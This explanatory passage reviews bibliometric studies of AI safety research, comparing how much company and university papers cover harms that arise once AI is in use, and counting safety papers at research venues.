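Strauss and colleagues looked at more companies and a wider range of harms. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities, dated from January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. After they divided the credit for joint papers, this research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' safety and reliability work concentrated on training and testing models before release.

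The companies published much less about what happens once AI is in use. Only about 4% of their papers covered areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They published 8 papers on misinformation, while the universities published 53. None of the papers on how AI influences behaviour covered addiction or the relationships that people form with chatbots, although both had already caused concern. Strauss and his colleagues blame both a preoccupation with extreme future risks and commercial incentives, including the fear that detailed records would help people sue.

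The universities' figure was only 6%, however, and they have no product to protect. Lack of access to the companies' data may explain part of the low figure. The method may also explain part of it, since the researchers searched titles and abstracts for certain words and would have missed papers that used others. The comparison supports the view that companies neglect these harms, but it is weaker evidence of why they do.

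*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that AI safety papers at ten research venues rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. In 2025 they outnumbered AI ethics papers for the first time in that period. The count includes universities and independent groups, so it doesn't show whether companies paid for more research. Growth did not reach every subject. The four machine-learning venues that published most of the safety research had only 30 papers focused on race among 3,307 on safety and ethics. People harmed by a biased system are often not the ones who choose or pay for it, so the market gives developers little reason to do this research.
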